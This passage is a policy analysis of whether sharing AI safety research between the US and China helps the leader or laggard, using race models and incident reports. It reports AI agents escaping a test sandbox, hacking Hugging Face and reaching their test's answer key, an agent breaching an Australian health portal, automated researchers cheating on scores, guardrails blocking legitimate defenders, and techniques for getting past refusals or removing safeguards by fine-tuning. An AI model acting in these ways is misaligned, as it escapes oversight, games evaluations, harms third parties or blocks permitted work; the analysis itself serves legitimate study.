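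Whether publication makes the race safer depends mostly on the gap in capability between the teams. Suppose there is full enmity (e = 1) and the leader's capability is 1.6. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8. If both publish and the laggard's capability turns out to be 1.5, the leader's safety level falls to 0.1 and a disaster becomes 90 percent likely. If the laggard's capability turns out to be 0.4, the leader can choose complete safety. With full enmity, publication makes the race safer whenever the laggard is less than half as capable as the leader.

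*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a later paper by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, supports the same conclusion. In their model, a team that is slightly behind can still win. Public information leads teams that are far apart to take fewer risks and teams that are close to take more, and on balance it is less dangerous than private information unless a small lead is nearly certain to win. The reduction in risk-taking is consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's result that firms able to observe each other may both stop.

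Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that frank publication by both sides could frighten each into cutting corners on safety, which should worry American officials who believe that China is close behind. But the model assumes that there is one winner, that capabilities are fixed, and that every team knows exactly how safety work affects the risk. Nobody in it can learn from a publication that AI is more dangerous than they thought, or how to make it safer. It also assumes that teams learn each other's capabilities precisely, while the scores in a system card are hard to compare with anyone else's. The model is most relevant to a publication that reveals a narrow gap and contains nothing else of use. A list of benchmark scores fits that description better than Chen and colleagues' paper does.

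### Assuming the worst

Sheehan thinks silence is the greater danger. He argues that if American and Chinese leaders lack information about each other's testing and guardrails, each will assume that the other has given up on safety to win a reckless race. He doesn't expect either side to trust what the other says, but he thinks a long technical conversation shows whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, which helps predict what it will do.

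Sheehan is concerned with what each side knows about the other's safety work, whereas Armstrong and colleagues vary what teams know about capability. In their model, each team correctly predicts how careful the other will be, so the mistake that worries Sheehan can't happen, but it is easy to add. Suppose that e is ½ and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader judges the laggard correctly, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the laggard chooses 0.3, and the chance of a disaster is 40 percent. If the leader wrongly believes that the laggard has abandoned safety, it cuts its own level to 0.3 to be sure of winning. The chance of a disaster then rises to 70 percent, even though the laggard's safety level is still 0.3.

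A leader could benefit from reading about a laggard's safeguards, which gives Washington a reason to want Chinese publications. But if the laggard learned that the leader had chosen a safety level of 0.8 and would not change it, the laggard could win with a level just under 0.5, and would prefer that to losing. Proof that a developer is unusually careful may therefore invite a competitor to overtake it. OpenAI says that its new monitoring of Astra carries a "significant compute cost". This disclosure reassures anyone worried that OpenAI is reckless, but it also shows competitors that the company is spending computing power on something other than speed.

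A government can't choose to reveal only its safeguards, because information about safeguards usually comes with information about capabilities. OpenAI could hardly explain why Astra needs such heavy monitoring without saying what Astra can do. Talks like those Sheehan recommends separate the two somewhat better, since officials can describe how they test for a danger without giving the scores, but they inform only the people who attend.

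### Redaction, delay and methods without results

Developers already redact some of their safety findings. OpenAI is withholding the names of the browser and operating system that Astra broke into, and how the attacks worked, while the makers fix the flaws. It leaves its detailed scenarios for biological attacks out of the system card but shows them to selected outside experts. It also has a fuller internal report on its safeguards. Most readers therefore have to accept the company's conclusions without being able to check them, and experts OpenAI selects may be less inclined to object than those it didn't choose.

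A redacted report can still be informative. In another test, Astra attacked 22 pieces of software similar to some that OpenAI uses internally. OpenAI doesn't name the programs, because all but one of the flaws were previously unknown. It does report that Astra broke four of five that run code, five of fourteen that read files, and one of three that control outgoing traffic. OpenAI says it doesn't rely on this software alone for its security, but the results give a hostile reader some idea of where to look first.

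Bucknall and colleagues describe an arrangement that could make redaction more acceptable between rivals. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let one another fly over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each side knew in advance how much the other would see. Washington and Beijing could similarly agree to report whether a model had passed a given danger level without sharing the underlying scores. Such an agreement may not last, however. The United States left the treaty in 2020, and Russia followed in 2021.

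Delay suits information that soon stops being sensitive. A software flaw is dangerous to publish before the repair and fairly harmless afterwards, and a capability score gives away little once customers can test the model. Anthropic's paper on the early version of Opus 4.8 didn't reveal an unreleased model, because the one it tested was already on sale. But the people who need a safety finding may need it at once. If OpenAI had waited six months to report that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor, its customers would have trusted a weaker safeguard, and other developers would have had less reason to check their own models for the problem. A delay in August would have hidden Astra for another four weeks from competitors, and also from outsiders who had a view on whether OpenAI should be running it.

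A developer could also publish a method without its results. In Chen and colleagues' system, Claude has to write a short paper describing each method before it sees any score, so a set of such papers already exists. Sharing only those papers would give other developers the ideas while telling them less about what the author had achieved. A system card does nearly the opposite, giving results without methods, so it reveals the author's position but does little for anyone else's safety. If relative gains are the concern, sharing only the method may be better, provided the method doesn't also improve capability.

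Withholding results protects little when they are easy to reproduce. Chen and colleagues' system produced 1,601 methods and allowed each about half an hour of training on one chip, or roughly 800 chip-hours in total, a tiny fraction of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Any large laboratory could rerun the whole set and find out which methods work. Results from a model as large as Astra would be much harder to reproduce, so withholding them would protect more.

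Smaller laboratories and universities would lose most if results were withheld, because they can't afford many failed attempts. They would also lose the warnings that come with results. Chen and colleagues found that improvements from training against a single safety test didn't carry over to other tests, and that 2.4 percent of the attempts involved cheating, usually by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. A reader who saw only the methods would have to discover both problems again. Bowkis and colleagues worry about errors that nobody notices, which is another reason to publish results, since outside researchers have little chance of finding mistakes in results they have never seen. Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold results, so they may readily agree if a government asks them to publish less for national security.

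## Whether the leader or the laggard gains more

The simplest reason to think that the laggard gains more from sharing is that it has done less of the research itself. A laboratory that finds a good safety method has usually tried many that failed, and a rival that reads about the method can skip those failures. Anthropic's automated researchers tried 1,601 methods, for example, but another developer needs only the few that worked. The laggard can use the resources it saves to catch up.

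ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to meet less wind. It estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if the laboratories could not follow so closely. Following the leader therefore seems to shorten China's lag by about seven months.

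Safety papers can account for only part of that. ChinaTalk's other channels include training on the output of American models (distillation), copying efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proved, and theft. In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States. They don't list published research among the American contributions, and they think distillation deserves special attention, partly because it may be easier to stop. An American official who wants to keep the lead probably has more to lose through channels other than safety research.

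### The gap in late 2026

How much a laggard's saving matters depends partly on how far behind it is. Three organizations have expressed the gap in months, roughly the time since the best American models were as good as the Chinese ones are now. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many tests into one score. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests general ability in fields such as mathematics and software engineering. Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI, measures hacking, and reports its results in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

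| Measured by | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 and leading American models | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and American models | About 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against closed models, on hacking | 4 to 7 months |

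The comparisons of open and closed models are only a rough proxy for comparisons of China and the United States, since some Chinese models are closed. But the highest-scoring open models in Epoch AI's data are Chinese.

AISI's figure is lower than the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI regards the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also warns that the result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump in hacking ability that two American models made in April 2026.

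The Decoder reports that in a joint British and American test, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a later Chinese model, did better than GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive hacking. CAISI cautions that its estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability is less certain than its estimates for other models because it rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

Press reports disagree about whether the gap between American and Chinese models is growing or shrinking. In October, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst quoted in The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) put the best Chinese models 3 percent behind on LiveBench, a public ranking, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. In November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, citing export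 controls and a crackdown on distillation. The different units may explain part of the disagreement, because scores tend to bunch near the top of a test, where a difference of two or three points can represent months of work. Only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese. Half a year is a reasonable working figure, with a somewhat smaller gap in some skills.

In Epoch AI's figures, the four-month gap between open and closed models corresponded to 8 points on its index, or 2 points a month. At that rate, a shared safety method that also raised a Chinese model's score by one point would close about two weeks of the gap. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, would presumably object to that. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes him as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts".

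### Chinese safety research

A country can trail in capability and still lead in safety research, or the reverse. RAND and Sheehan put the United States ahead in technical safety, based on informed opinion rather than counts of papers, researchers or money. RAND noted that in early 2025 China had no official national body equivalent to the American AI safety institute, but several Chinese institutions were doing similar work. Some of their senior staff had expressed concern about risks to the whole planet and supported international cooperation. So China already had people who could use a shared method, and some of them wanted to.

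There is better evidence about what Chinese developers do than about what their researchers know. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of recent open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, mainly when asked to reverse-engineer software, but AISI got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. Kimi K3 helped with offensive hacking without objecting, according to The Decoder.

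Ignorance is a poor explanation for Chinese developers' weak safeguards. Refusal training has been in the open literature for years, and DeepSeek has already used Anthropic's constitutional AI. The developers probably see little reason to work on safeguards that users can remove from an open-weight model. If so, another American paper on safeguards would save them almost no work, because they weren't going to do the research. It would also do little for the United States. The claim that the laggard gains more holds only if the laggard wants to use the method.

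The United States would be the learner in regulation. According to Sheehan, China has the world's most extensive and detailed rules on AI and introduced them without dramatically slowing innovation. Developers must register their models and have them tested against technical standards that experts from industry, universities and government write together. China has also built an end-to-end system for labelling AI-generated content, set strict rules for companion chatbots, and begun to develop safeguards for AI agents. Sheehan doesn't want Washington to copy all of this, since much of it conflicts with American views on free speech and the state's power over companies, but he notes that Chinese policy experts readily borrow good ideas from the United States.

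Lessons of this kind could serve as compensation in Grieco's sense and would be hard to convert into power, since knowing how to run a register of models doesn't improve anyone's model. But Washington can already read China's published rules, so in a deal Beijing could offer what it hasn't published, such as which kinds of incident companies fail to report and which tests turned out to be useless.

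### Why the leader might gain more

The United States can regulate, inspect or sue its own laboratories but not Chinese ones, though it may still suffer the damage if a Chinese model fails or falls into the wrong hands. Sharing a safety method is one of the few ways it can reduce that danger without Beijing's agreement.

Whether this benefits the leader more depends on where the harm falls. Suppose that accidents and misuse of Chinese AI cause 10 units of damage a year, and a shared method halves it. If the United States suffers 30% of the damage and China the rest, the United States gains 1.5 and China gains 3.5, plus whatever it saves on research. The United States gains more only if it suffers well over half of the damage. That is unlikely when a medical system fails in a Chinese hospital, but plausible when criminals download a Chinese model and use it against American companies, which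 are richer targets.

But American safeguards do least in that situation, because users of a downloaded model can remove or avoid most of them. The United States would gain most from methods that still work after a model is released, such as keeping dangerous knowledge out of it from the start. Anthropic's classifiers could work as intended on closed Chinese models, but a larger share of the benefit would go to the models' users, most of whom are probably in China.

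A laggard may also take more risks because it is behind. The United States would then face more danger from China than China faces from it, so it would gain more from making its rival safer. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a widening gap can push the weaker player to cut corners when the safety tax is low. This is intuitive, since a football team that is losing near the end sends its defenders forward. Researchers can test whether people developing a technology behave the same way.

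### An experiment on falling behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is one of the few direct tests. The experimenters recruited 471 paid participants through the website Prolific and analysed the results of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. If both players chose Unsafe, each immediately earned 2 units. If both chose Safe, each earned 1. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player who had advanced further by the end received a prize of 100 units, worth £2.

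A winner could still lose everything to a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. A winner in the 60 percent group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds therefore had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

After the first round, players chose Unsafe 58 percent of the time. The data supported neither of the experimenters' two main preregistered predictions. Players with a maximum risk of 90 percent were no more careful than those with a maximum of 60 percent, and both groups chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. A separate test of players' willingness to gamble also did not predict how they behaved. The 10 percent group, which the experimenters added later, chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time.

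The finding in the title came from exploring the data afterwards, and it holds only in some circumstances. In the fullest version of the main analysis, when both players had just chosen Safe, each further step behind multiplied a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.34, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 57 percent. But when the player's own last choice had been Unsafe, the estimates suggest that players who were behind were slightly less likely to choose Unsafe again. A simpler version that ignores previous choices when estimating the effect of position also weakly suggests that players who were behind were less likely to choose Unsafe.

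Players responded more clearly to what their opponent had just done. For someone who had just chosen Safe, an opponent's Unsafe choice was associated with about 1.8 times the odds of switching, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 65 percent. This association appears in every version of the main analysis that includes the opponent's last choice. In the analysis the experimenters planned in advance, it is smaller and falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The experimenters warn against treating any of these associations as causal, because each choice depends on the whole history of the race.

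A £2 prize is a much smaller stake than national security, and other features of the game also limit how well its results apply to states. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who was certain to lose could choose Unsafe without risk, whereas an accident in China would hurt China whether or not it was ahead. The setback also never harmed the opponent, which leaves out the leader's main reason to care about a reckless laggard. And each player saw what the other had chosen, while Washington and Beijing have to guess.

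The experiment therefore gives only weak support to the idea that falling behind makes a developer reckless, and better support to the idea that each side reacts to the other's recklessness. If states imitate each other, a leader has another reason to want a safer laggard, because it would feel less pressure to cut corners itself. The laggard would have the same reason to want a safer leader, so this doesn't show which of them gains more.

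### Spending a lead on safety

Sharing could also make the leader less safe. A developer that is six months ahead can stop to test a model and still be first, but one that is two weeks ahead probably can't. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, applies this argument to the whole American industry. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes his view that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, and should therefore keep the lead "as large as possible." By this reasoning, sharing a method that closes two weeks of the gap leaves American laboratories two fewer weeks for testing.

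A lead also gives defenders time. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare before similar hacking abilities become available without the same safeguards. If sharing shortens that gap, hospitals, for example, have less time to fix their software. A shared method has to make Chinese models considerably safer to offset this.

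Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, doubts that Washington would ever use its lead to be more cautious. When she asked people there how far ahead was far enough, nobody had a clear answer, and current policies implied that a larger lead was always better. She argues that Americans keep finding new reasons, many of them poor, to think China is about to catch up. For example, people cite Chinese researchers who return home, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. If anxiety rather than the size of the gap determines when the United States feels safe enough to slow down, an extra two weeks of lead would not improve safety.

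A laboratory deciding whether to delay a release looks first at its nearest competitor, which is usually another American company. A long lead over China doesn't protect Anthropic from OpenAI, so American laboratories could use the national lead for safety only if they slowed down together, by agreement or because the law required it.

If American companies slowed down, their lead might last longer than it appears. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese progress would slow as well, because Chinese laboratories would have less to follow. Holding back American models for six more months would leave them with roughly six fewer months of new models to learn from. Suppose China advanced at half its usual speed with nobody to follow. A seven-month lead would then let the United States stand still for 14 months. The lead would be less precarious, but each month of it would be more valuable, since giving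 up one month would shorten the possible pause by two.

### When the rival would have found it anyway

People usually treat a rival's likelihood of rediscovering a method as a reason to share it, though RAND thinks that even a few months' delay could matter. But sharing also achieves little when the rival is close to finding the method, because China would soon have become safer on its own, and the United States would have benefited without doing anything.

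Suppose that China's use of a method is worth 1 a month to each country, and that discovering it would cost China 3. If China would otherwise take a year to discover it, sharing gives the United States 12 and China 15. By Grieco's formula, Washington refuses only if k, its sensitivity to gaps in gains, is above 4. If China would take only three months, the gains are 3 and 6, and Washington refuses if k is above 1. Faster rediscovery makes sharing harder to justify because it shortens the period of extra safety, while China still saves the full cost of discovery.

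But a laboratory three months from a discovery has probably already paid for most of it. If only a quarter of the cost remains, the gains are 3 and 3.75, and the threshold returns to 4. Rediscovery then reduces the stakes without changing which decision is right. Rediscovery would favour sharing more clearly if a common method had benefits that separate discoveries lacked, such as letting researchers in both countries look for flaws in the same design.

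Months of secrecy may matter less than RAND fears. Chinese accounts of using human feedback and constitutional AI appeared more than a year after the American papers, although companies may have adopted both methods earlier without saying so. If a rival can take more than a year to visibly use a public method, hiding one for three months may not be what holds it back. RAND's answer depends on AI progress becoming much faster, which would probably shorten the time to rediscovery too.

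### How the objection looks from Beijing

A Chinese official could make a relative-gains objection to American safety standards, because they are easier to meet for whoever has more computing power. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China. If two laboratories differed by that ratio, tests that took 1 percent of the American laboratory's computing power would take 16 percent of the Chinese one's. The Chinese laboratory would have to delay its next model, and the standards would help keep the American one ahead.

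Grieco's formula also applies to the laggard. Suppose a common standard prevents accidents worth 4 to each country, and complying costs the United States 1 and China 2. The United States then gains 3 and China gains 2. China would refuse if its k were above 2, even though it would be better off with the standard than without one.

The content of a standard could matter more than the cost of complying with it. Most leading Chinese companies release their best models openly, as 80,000 Hours notes, which has made the models popular abroad but brings in little money. A standard based on American practice might require monitoring and classifiers, which a developer can't apply to every copy of an open-weight model. Such a standard would effectively forbid the open releases Chinese companies compete with, while American companies could carry on much as before. The Americans who wrote it might not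 have intended this, but officials in Beijing couldn't be sure.

Some American arguments for caution would add to that suspicion. Amodei wants as large a lead as possible so that it is safe to slow down, and ChinaTalk suggests that longer delays before release might even widen the true gap. Both arguments are meant to show that the United States can be careful without falling behind. But a Chinese reader could equally conclude that American caution and American primacy go together, and that any country joining in would be agreeing to stay second.

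This objection is weaker where China regulates more than the United States does. Chinese companies already have to register and test their models, so a common standard on those points might require American companies to change more than Chinese ones. China could also write its own standards and offer them to other countries, which worries some Americans for the same reason.

Matching the amount of testing to a developer's computing power would deal with much of the cost problem. Open weights are harder to deal with, because a standard that required control over access would exclude China's most successful models, while one that exempted open models would leave out the models hackers can most easily misuse.

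## Accidents and misuse that harm both sides

The main reply to the relative-gains objection is that a state that makes its rival's AI systems safer also protects its own people, because harm from AI often falls on someone other than the party that causes it. For example, a hacker who downloads a Chinese open-weight model can use it against a company in Ohio as easily as against one in Guangdong. Rivals already cooperate against other dangers that cross borders. Bucknall and colleagues cite American and Chinese agreements to fight money laundering through cryptocurrency. They suggest that a state could also share a technique that reliably makes an AI system less likely to copy and improve itself without human approval, provided the technique reveals nothing sensitive.

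### The reply in Grieco's formula

Suppose that sharing a method spares each country a harm H and also gives the rival extra power G. The sharer's gain, V, is then H, and the rival's gain, W, is H + G. Both sides avoid the same harm, so it cancels out of the gap, and U = V − k(W − V) becomes

U = H − kG

If H is 3 and G is 4, the deal is worth 3 − 4k to the sharer. It is worth 3 to an egoist, 1 to a state with a k of ½, and −1 to a state with a k of 1, which therefore refuses. The sharer gains only if k is below 0.75.

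A greater danger makes sharing easier to justify. If H were 12, the threshold would rise to 3, but only because the sharer's own gain is larger. The gap is still 4, so a state that cared only about rank would refuse to share whether H was 3 or 300. The reply can persuade a government that weighs both kinds of gain, but not one that accepts any loss as long as its rival loses as much. Probably no government is quite that indifferent to its own losses.

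The two countries may not be equally exposed. If the sharer avoids a harm of Hs and the rival avoids Hr, the formula becomes U = Hs − k(Hr + G − Hs). In the table below, G stays at 4 and the total harm avoided stays at 6, and only the split of that harm between the two countries varies.

| Harm the sharer avoids | Harm the rival avoids | Gap in the rival's favour | Sharer refuses if k exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
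| 5 | 1 | 0 | No value of k |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 5 | 8 | 0.13 |

A method that protects American companies from criminals probably belongs near the top of the table, and one that protects Chinese patients near the bottom. Advocates of sharing could truthfully say that either method benefits both countries.

The formula assumes that the harm would cross the border, that the method would prevent it and that the rival would use the method. Recent incidents give some evidence on each point. In an interview with VOA, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. The strength of the reply differs considerably between the two cases.

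### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. According to OpenAI's later technical report, it ran the tests in an isolated environment and switched off certain safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents began messaging one another through an internal system for storing software packages, then exploited a previously unknown flaw in that system to reach the internet.

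The agents targeted Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models and data. They found exposed Hugging Face credentials and combined them with weaknesses in the company's systems (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*). Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that they reached the answer key to the test they were taking.

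OpenAI already had safeguards that might have stopped this. According to a heading in its report, its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. CyberScoop quotes a finding that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. OpenAI also ran its automatic review system on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. These are the company's own estimates, made after the event, and it has an interest in showing that its customers were safe.

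OpenAI also had several warning signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments but missed them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, later found evidence that the agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as 13 May. He told Reuters that catching this could have prevented the July breach (*OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, The Straits Times).

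A Chinese laboratory with all of OpenAI's safeguards could therefore have the same accident if it switched them off for a test and nobody watched the logs. It would learn more from an account of how to run such tests. OpenAI plans tighter network restrictions, better isolated test environments and more monitoring, and describing these measures would probably do little to improve a rival's models. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* quotes OpenAI's expectation that many other models, including open-source ones, "will soon reach comparable capabilities," so other laboratories may need this information soon.

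People usually offer the externality reply to Washington as a reason to make Chinese AI safer. In this breach, the unsafe system was American, so an official in Beijing could cite it as a reason for China to want OpenAI to be more careful.

Safeguards also hindered the defence. Hugging Face's security team first asked Anthropic's Claude models to analyse the attack logs, but the logs contained live attack commands, and the guardrails blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own hardware. If Z.ai had copied the American guardrails, the investigators would have had to remove them or find another model. H in the formula should therefore be the harm a safeguard prevents minus the harm it causes, and the harm caused may be substantial for safeguards against hacking.

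### The Australian health portal

VOA also reports that, after the Hugging Face breach, Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The harm crossed a border, since an American company's system affected another country's government.

But it fits the formula badly because Australia is neither the sharer nor the rival. Harm to a third country adds nothing to V or W unless Washington or Beijing cares about it. Washington has reasons to care about an ally, but sharing safeguards with China would not have protected the portal from an American agent. Australia needed OpenAI to control its agents and to tell others quickly when it failed to do so. Reuters found that OpenAI acknowledged some of the agents' activity only after outsiders had reported it.

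The incident channel that Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up might help more with accidents of this kind than exchanging safeguards would. Paul Triolo, a consultant who specializes in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent gaining unauthorized access to websites in either country would be a likely reason to notify the other. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. Notices between the two governments would still not reach countries like Australia.

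### Criminals and open-weight models

The reply to the relative-gains objection ought to be strongest for criminal misuse, because so many of the likely victims are American. Whether shared safeguards would help depends on whether they still work once a criminal has the model's weights.

Most safeguards don't survive for long once others have a model's weights. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples they choose. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that a few dozen examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers can also delete the code that prevents harmful uses. Many users lack the skill or motive to do this, but the people governments worry about most have both.

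Researchers have tried to build tamper-resistant safeguards, which would take about as much work to remove as training the model again. One approach, unlearning, tries to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that unlearning has tended to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated some of the best methods. Even a model that has forgotten something can use it again if a user puts it in the prompt.

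Bengio and colleagues report that outside testers defeated the best tamper-resistant unlearning methods with several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. A step is one adjustment of the model's parameters, so this figure isn't directly comparable to the ten examples, but neither is evidence that a determined criminal would be delayed for long.

Suppose criminals strip a shared safeguard often enough to cut the harm it prevents in each country from 3 to 1. Banks and hospitals that use the model honestly leave the safeguard in place, so the rival still gains 4 in power from a more dependable product. The highest k at which the sharer accepts therefore falls from 0.75 to 0.25. Open weights weaken the reply more than they weaken the objection.

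Filtering the training data looks more promising. In research that Bengio and colleagues cite, developers removed text about biological hazards before training a model. This made the model more than ten times as resistant to learning the material through fine-tuning as models protected only after training, because an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge. The method also gives a rival little extra power, because it keeps knowledge out of a model. If G is close to zero, the sharer gains at any ordinary value of k.

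Filtering probably works less well against hacking. Customers pay for secure code, and a model needs to understand software flaws to write it, so a Chinese company would be reluctant to remove that knowledge. Biology is easier to filter because few customers need to know how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

Developers could also share tests of how a model behaves after tampering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds that the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models include no such tests. OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only one known to have a published account of hostile fine-tuning before release. But a laboratory that fine-tunes its model to be as dangerous as possible is doing what an attacker would do, so detailed instructions for the test would help attackers as well as other laboratories.

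*The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the same fine-tuning attack also worked on a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, through the company's own fine-tuning service. Open weights are therefore not the whole problem, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can inspect the training examples and close an attacker's account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that attackers may use open models to find flaws in similar closed ones. A badly protected Chinese model could help someone attack an American one, which gives American companies another reason to care how Chinese developers test theirs.

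### When the rival is the attacker

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organizations around the world, and had succeeded in a few cases. Based on its own investigation, Anthropic believed the Chinese state sponsored the group. By Anthropic's account, the attackers split the work into small tasks that looked harmless and told Claude it was helping a cybersecurity firm with defensive tests.

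If the attribution is right, the attackers meant to harm their victims, and whatever they stole was a gain to the Chinese state. Suppose a safeguard would have spared the United States a loss of 3 and deprived China of intelligence worth 3. China would gain nothing by adopting it, however freely the United States shared it. Anthropic runs Claude itself, so it is in a much better position to apply the safeguard than Beijing is to accept it.

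If Anthropic described how it recognizes an attack split into parts, the attackers could learn to split their next one differently. American laboratories therefore have good reason to withhold such detection rules. This reason doesn't depend on relative gains, because sharing the rules would leave the laboratory worse off in absolute terms.

The case shows how a rival could take a shared method and apply it selectively. It doesn't show that Beijing wants unsafe AI in general, since a government can spy with one model while demanding that its companies sell well-guarded ones to the public. In the example with an H of 3 and a G of 4, suppose China uses the method only where it protects people in China. The United States then avoids no harm and China gains 7, so the deal is worth −7k to Washington, which refuses at any k above zero. If China also applied the method to half the uses that endanger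 Americans, the United States would gain 1.5 and China 7, and Washington would refuse if k exceeded about 0.27. Inspectors could check commercial models more easily than anything an intelligence agency runs.

### Whether the rival would be careful anyway

Some critics of sharing would say that if unsafe AI hurts China too, China has every reason to fix it without American help. That is partly true. China regulates its commercial models closely, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that both countries have a vital interest in averting a race to superintelligence. It finds that China's public statements and actions don't clearly suggest that it is trying to get there first.

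But a country acting in its own interest counts only the harm it would suffer itself. Suppose a safeguard would prevent a harm of 3 in each country and would cost China 4 to develop and apply. China would not adopt it, because it would avoid only 3, even though the two countries together would avoid 6. If American research lowers the cost to 2, China adopts the safeguard, and the United States avoids its harm of 3 as well. Sharing would change nothing if the cost were already 2, because China would adopt the safeguard anyway, or if the research lowered the cost only to 3.5, which is still more than the harm China would avoid.

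The critics are therefore right about methods that mainly protect the user, such as those that stop a hospital's system from making mistakes. Their argument is weaker for methods that mainly protect other people, because China's own incentives may be too weak.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also warns that China may feel compelled to race if the American belief in a race takes hold. Washington would strengthen that belief by withholding safety research and openly saying it did so to stay ahead. Grieco's formula leaves out this drawback of the objection because it compares the gains from one deal, not the effect of refusing it.

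### Racing under a shared danger

Economists who model races have found that a shared danger doesn't guarantee restraint. In Gan's model of three laboratories, a catastrophe at one destroys the prize for all, but each laboratory counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. When all three race at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If each counted all of the danger it added, the chance would fall to 33 percent. If each still counted only a third but speed no longer helped it win the commercial prize, the chance would be 12 percent. A common rule on the pace of research would lower it to about 6 percent.

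In this example, making laboratories feel the full harm they cause helps a great deal, but the race is still dangerous because they compete for first place. Gan assumed a racing speed and then set the contest's reward for speed to match it, so these figures illustrate a mechanism rather than measure a real industry. When he starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the contest matters less.

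In Gan's model, too, laboratories respond to better safety research by racing faster, which cancels some of the benefit. Making safety work 25 percent more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the laboratories kept their pace. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tries, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain, similar to the roughly one third that risk compensation cancelled in the example built on Jensen and colleagues' model.

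#### Two countries

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) extends the analysis to a leading country and a follower about six months behind, whose AI can also cause a global catastrophe. In one case, the leader slows to the constant speed that minimizes global risk while keeping its lead. The chance of catastrophe is still 57 percent, and the follower accounts for 33 of those percentage points. A leader in this position has much to gain from a safer follower.

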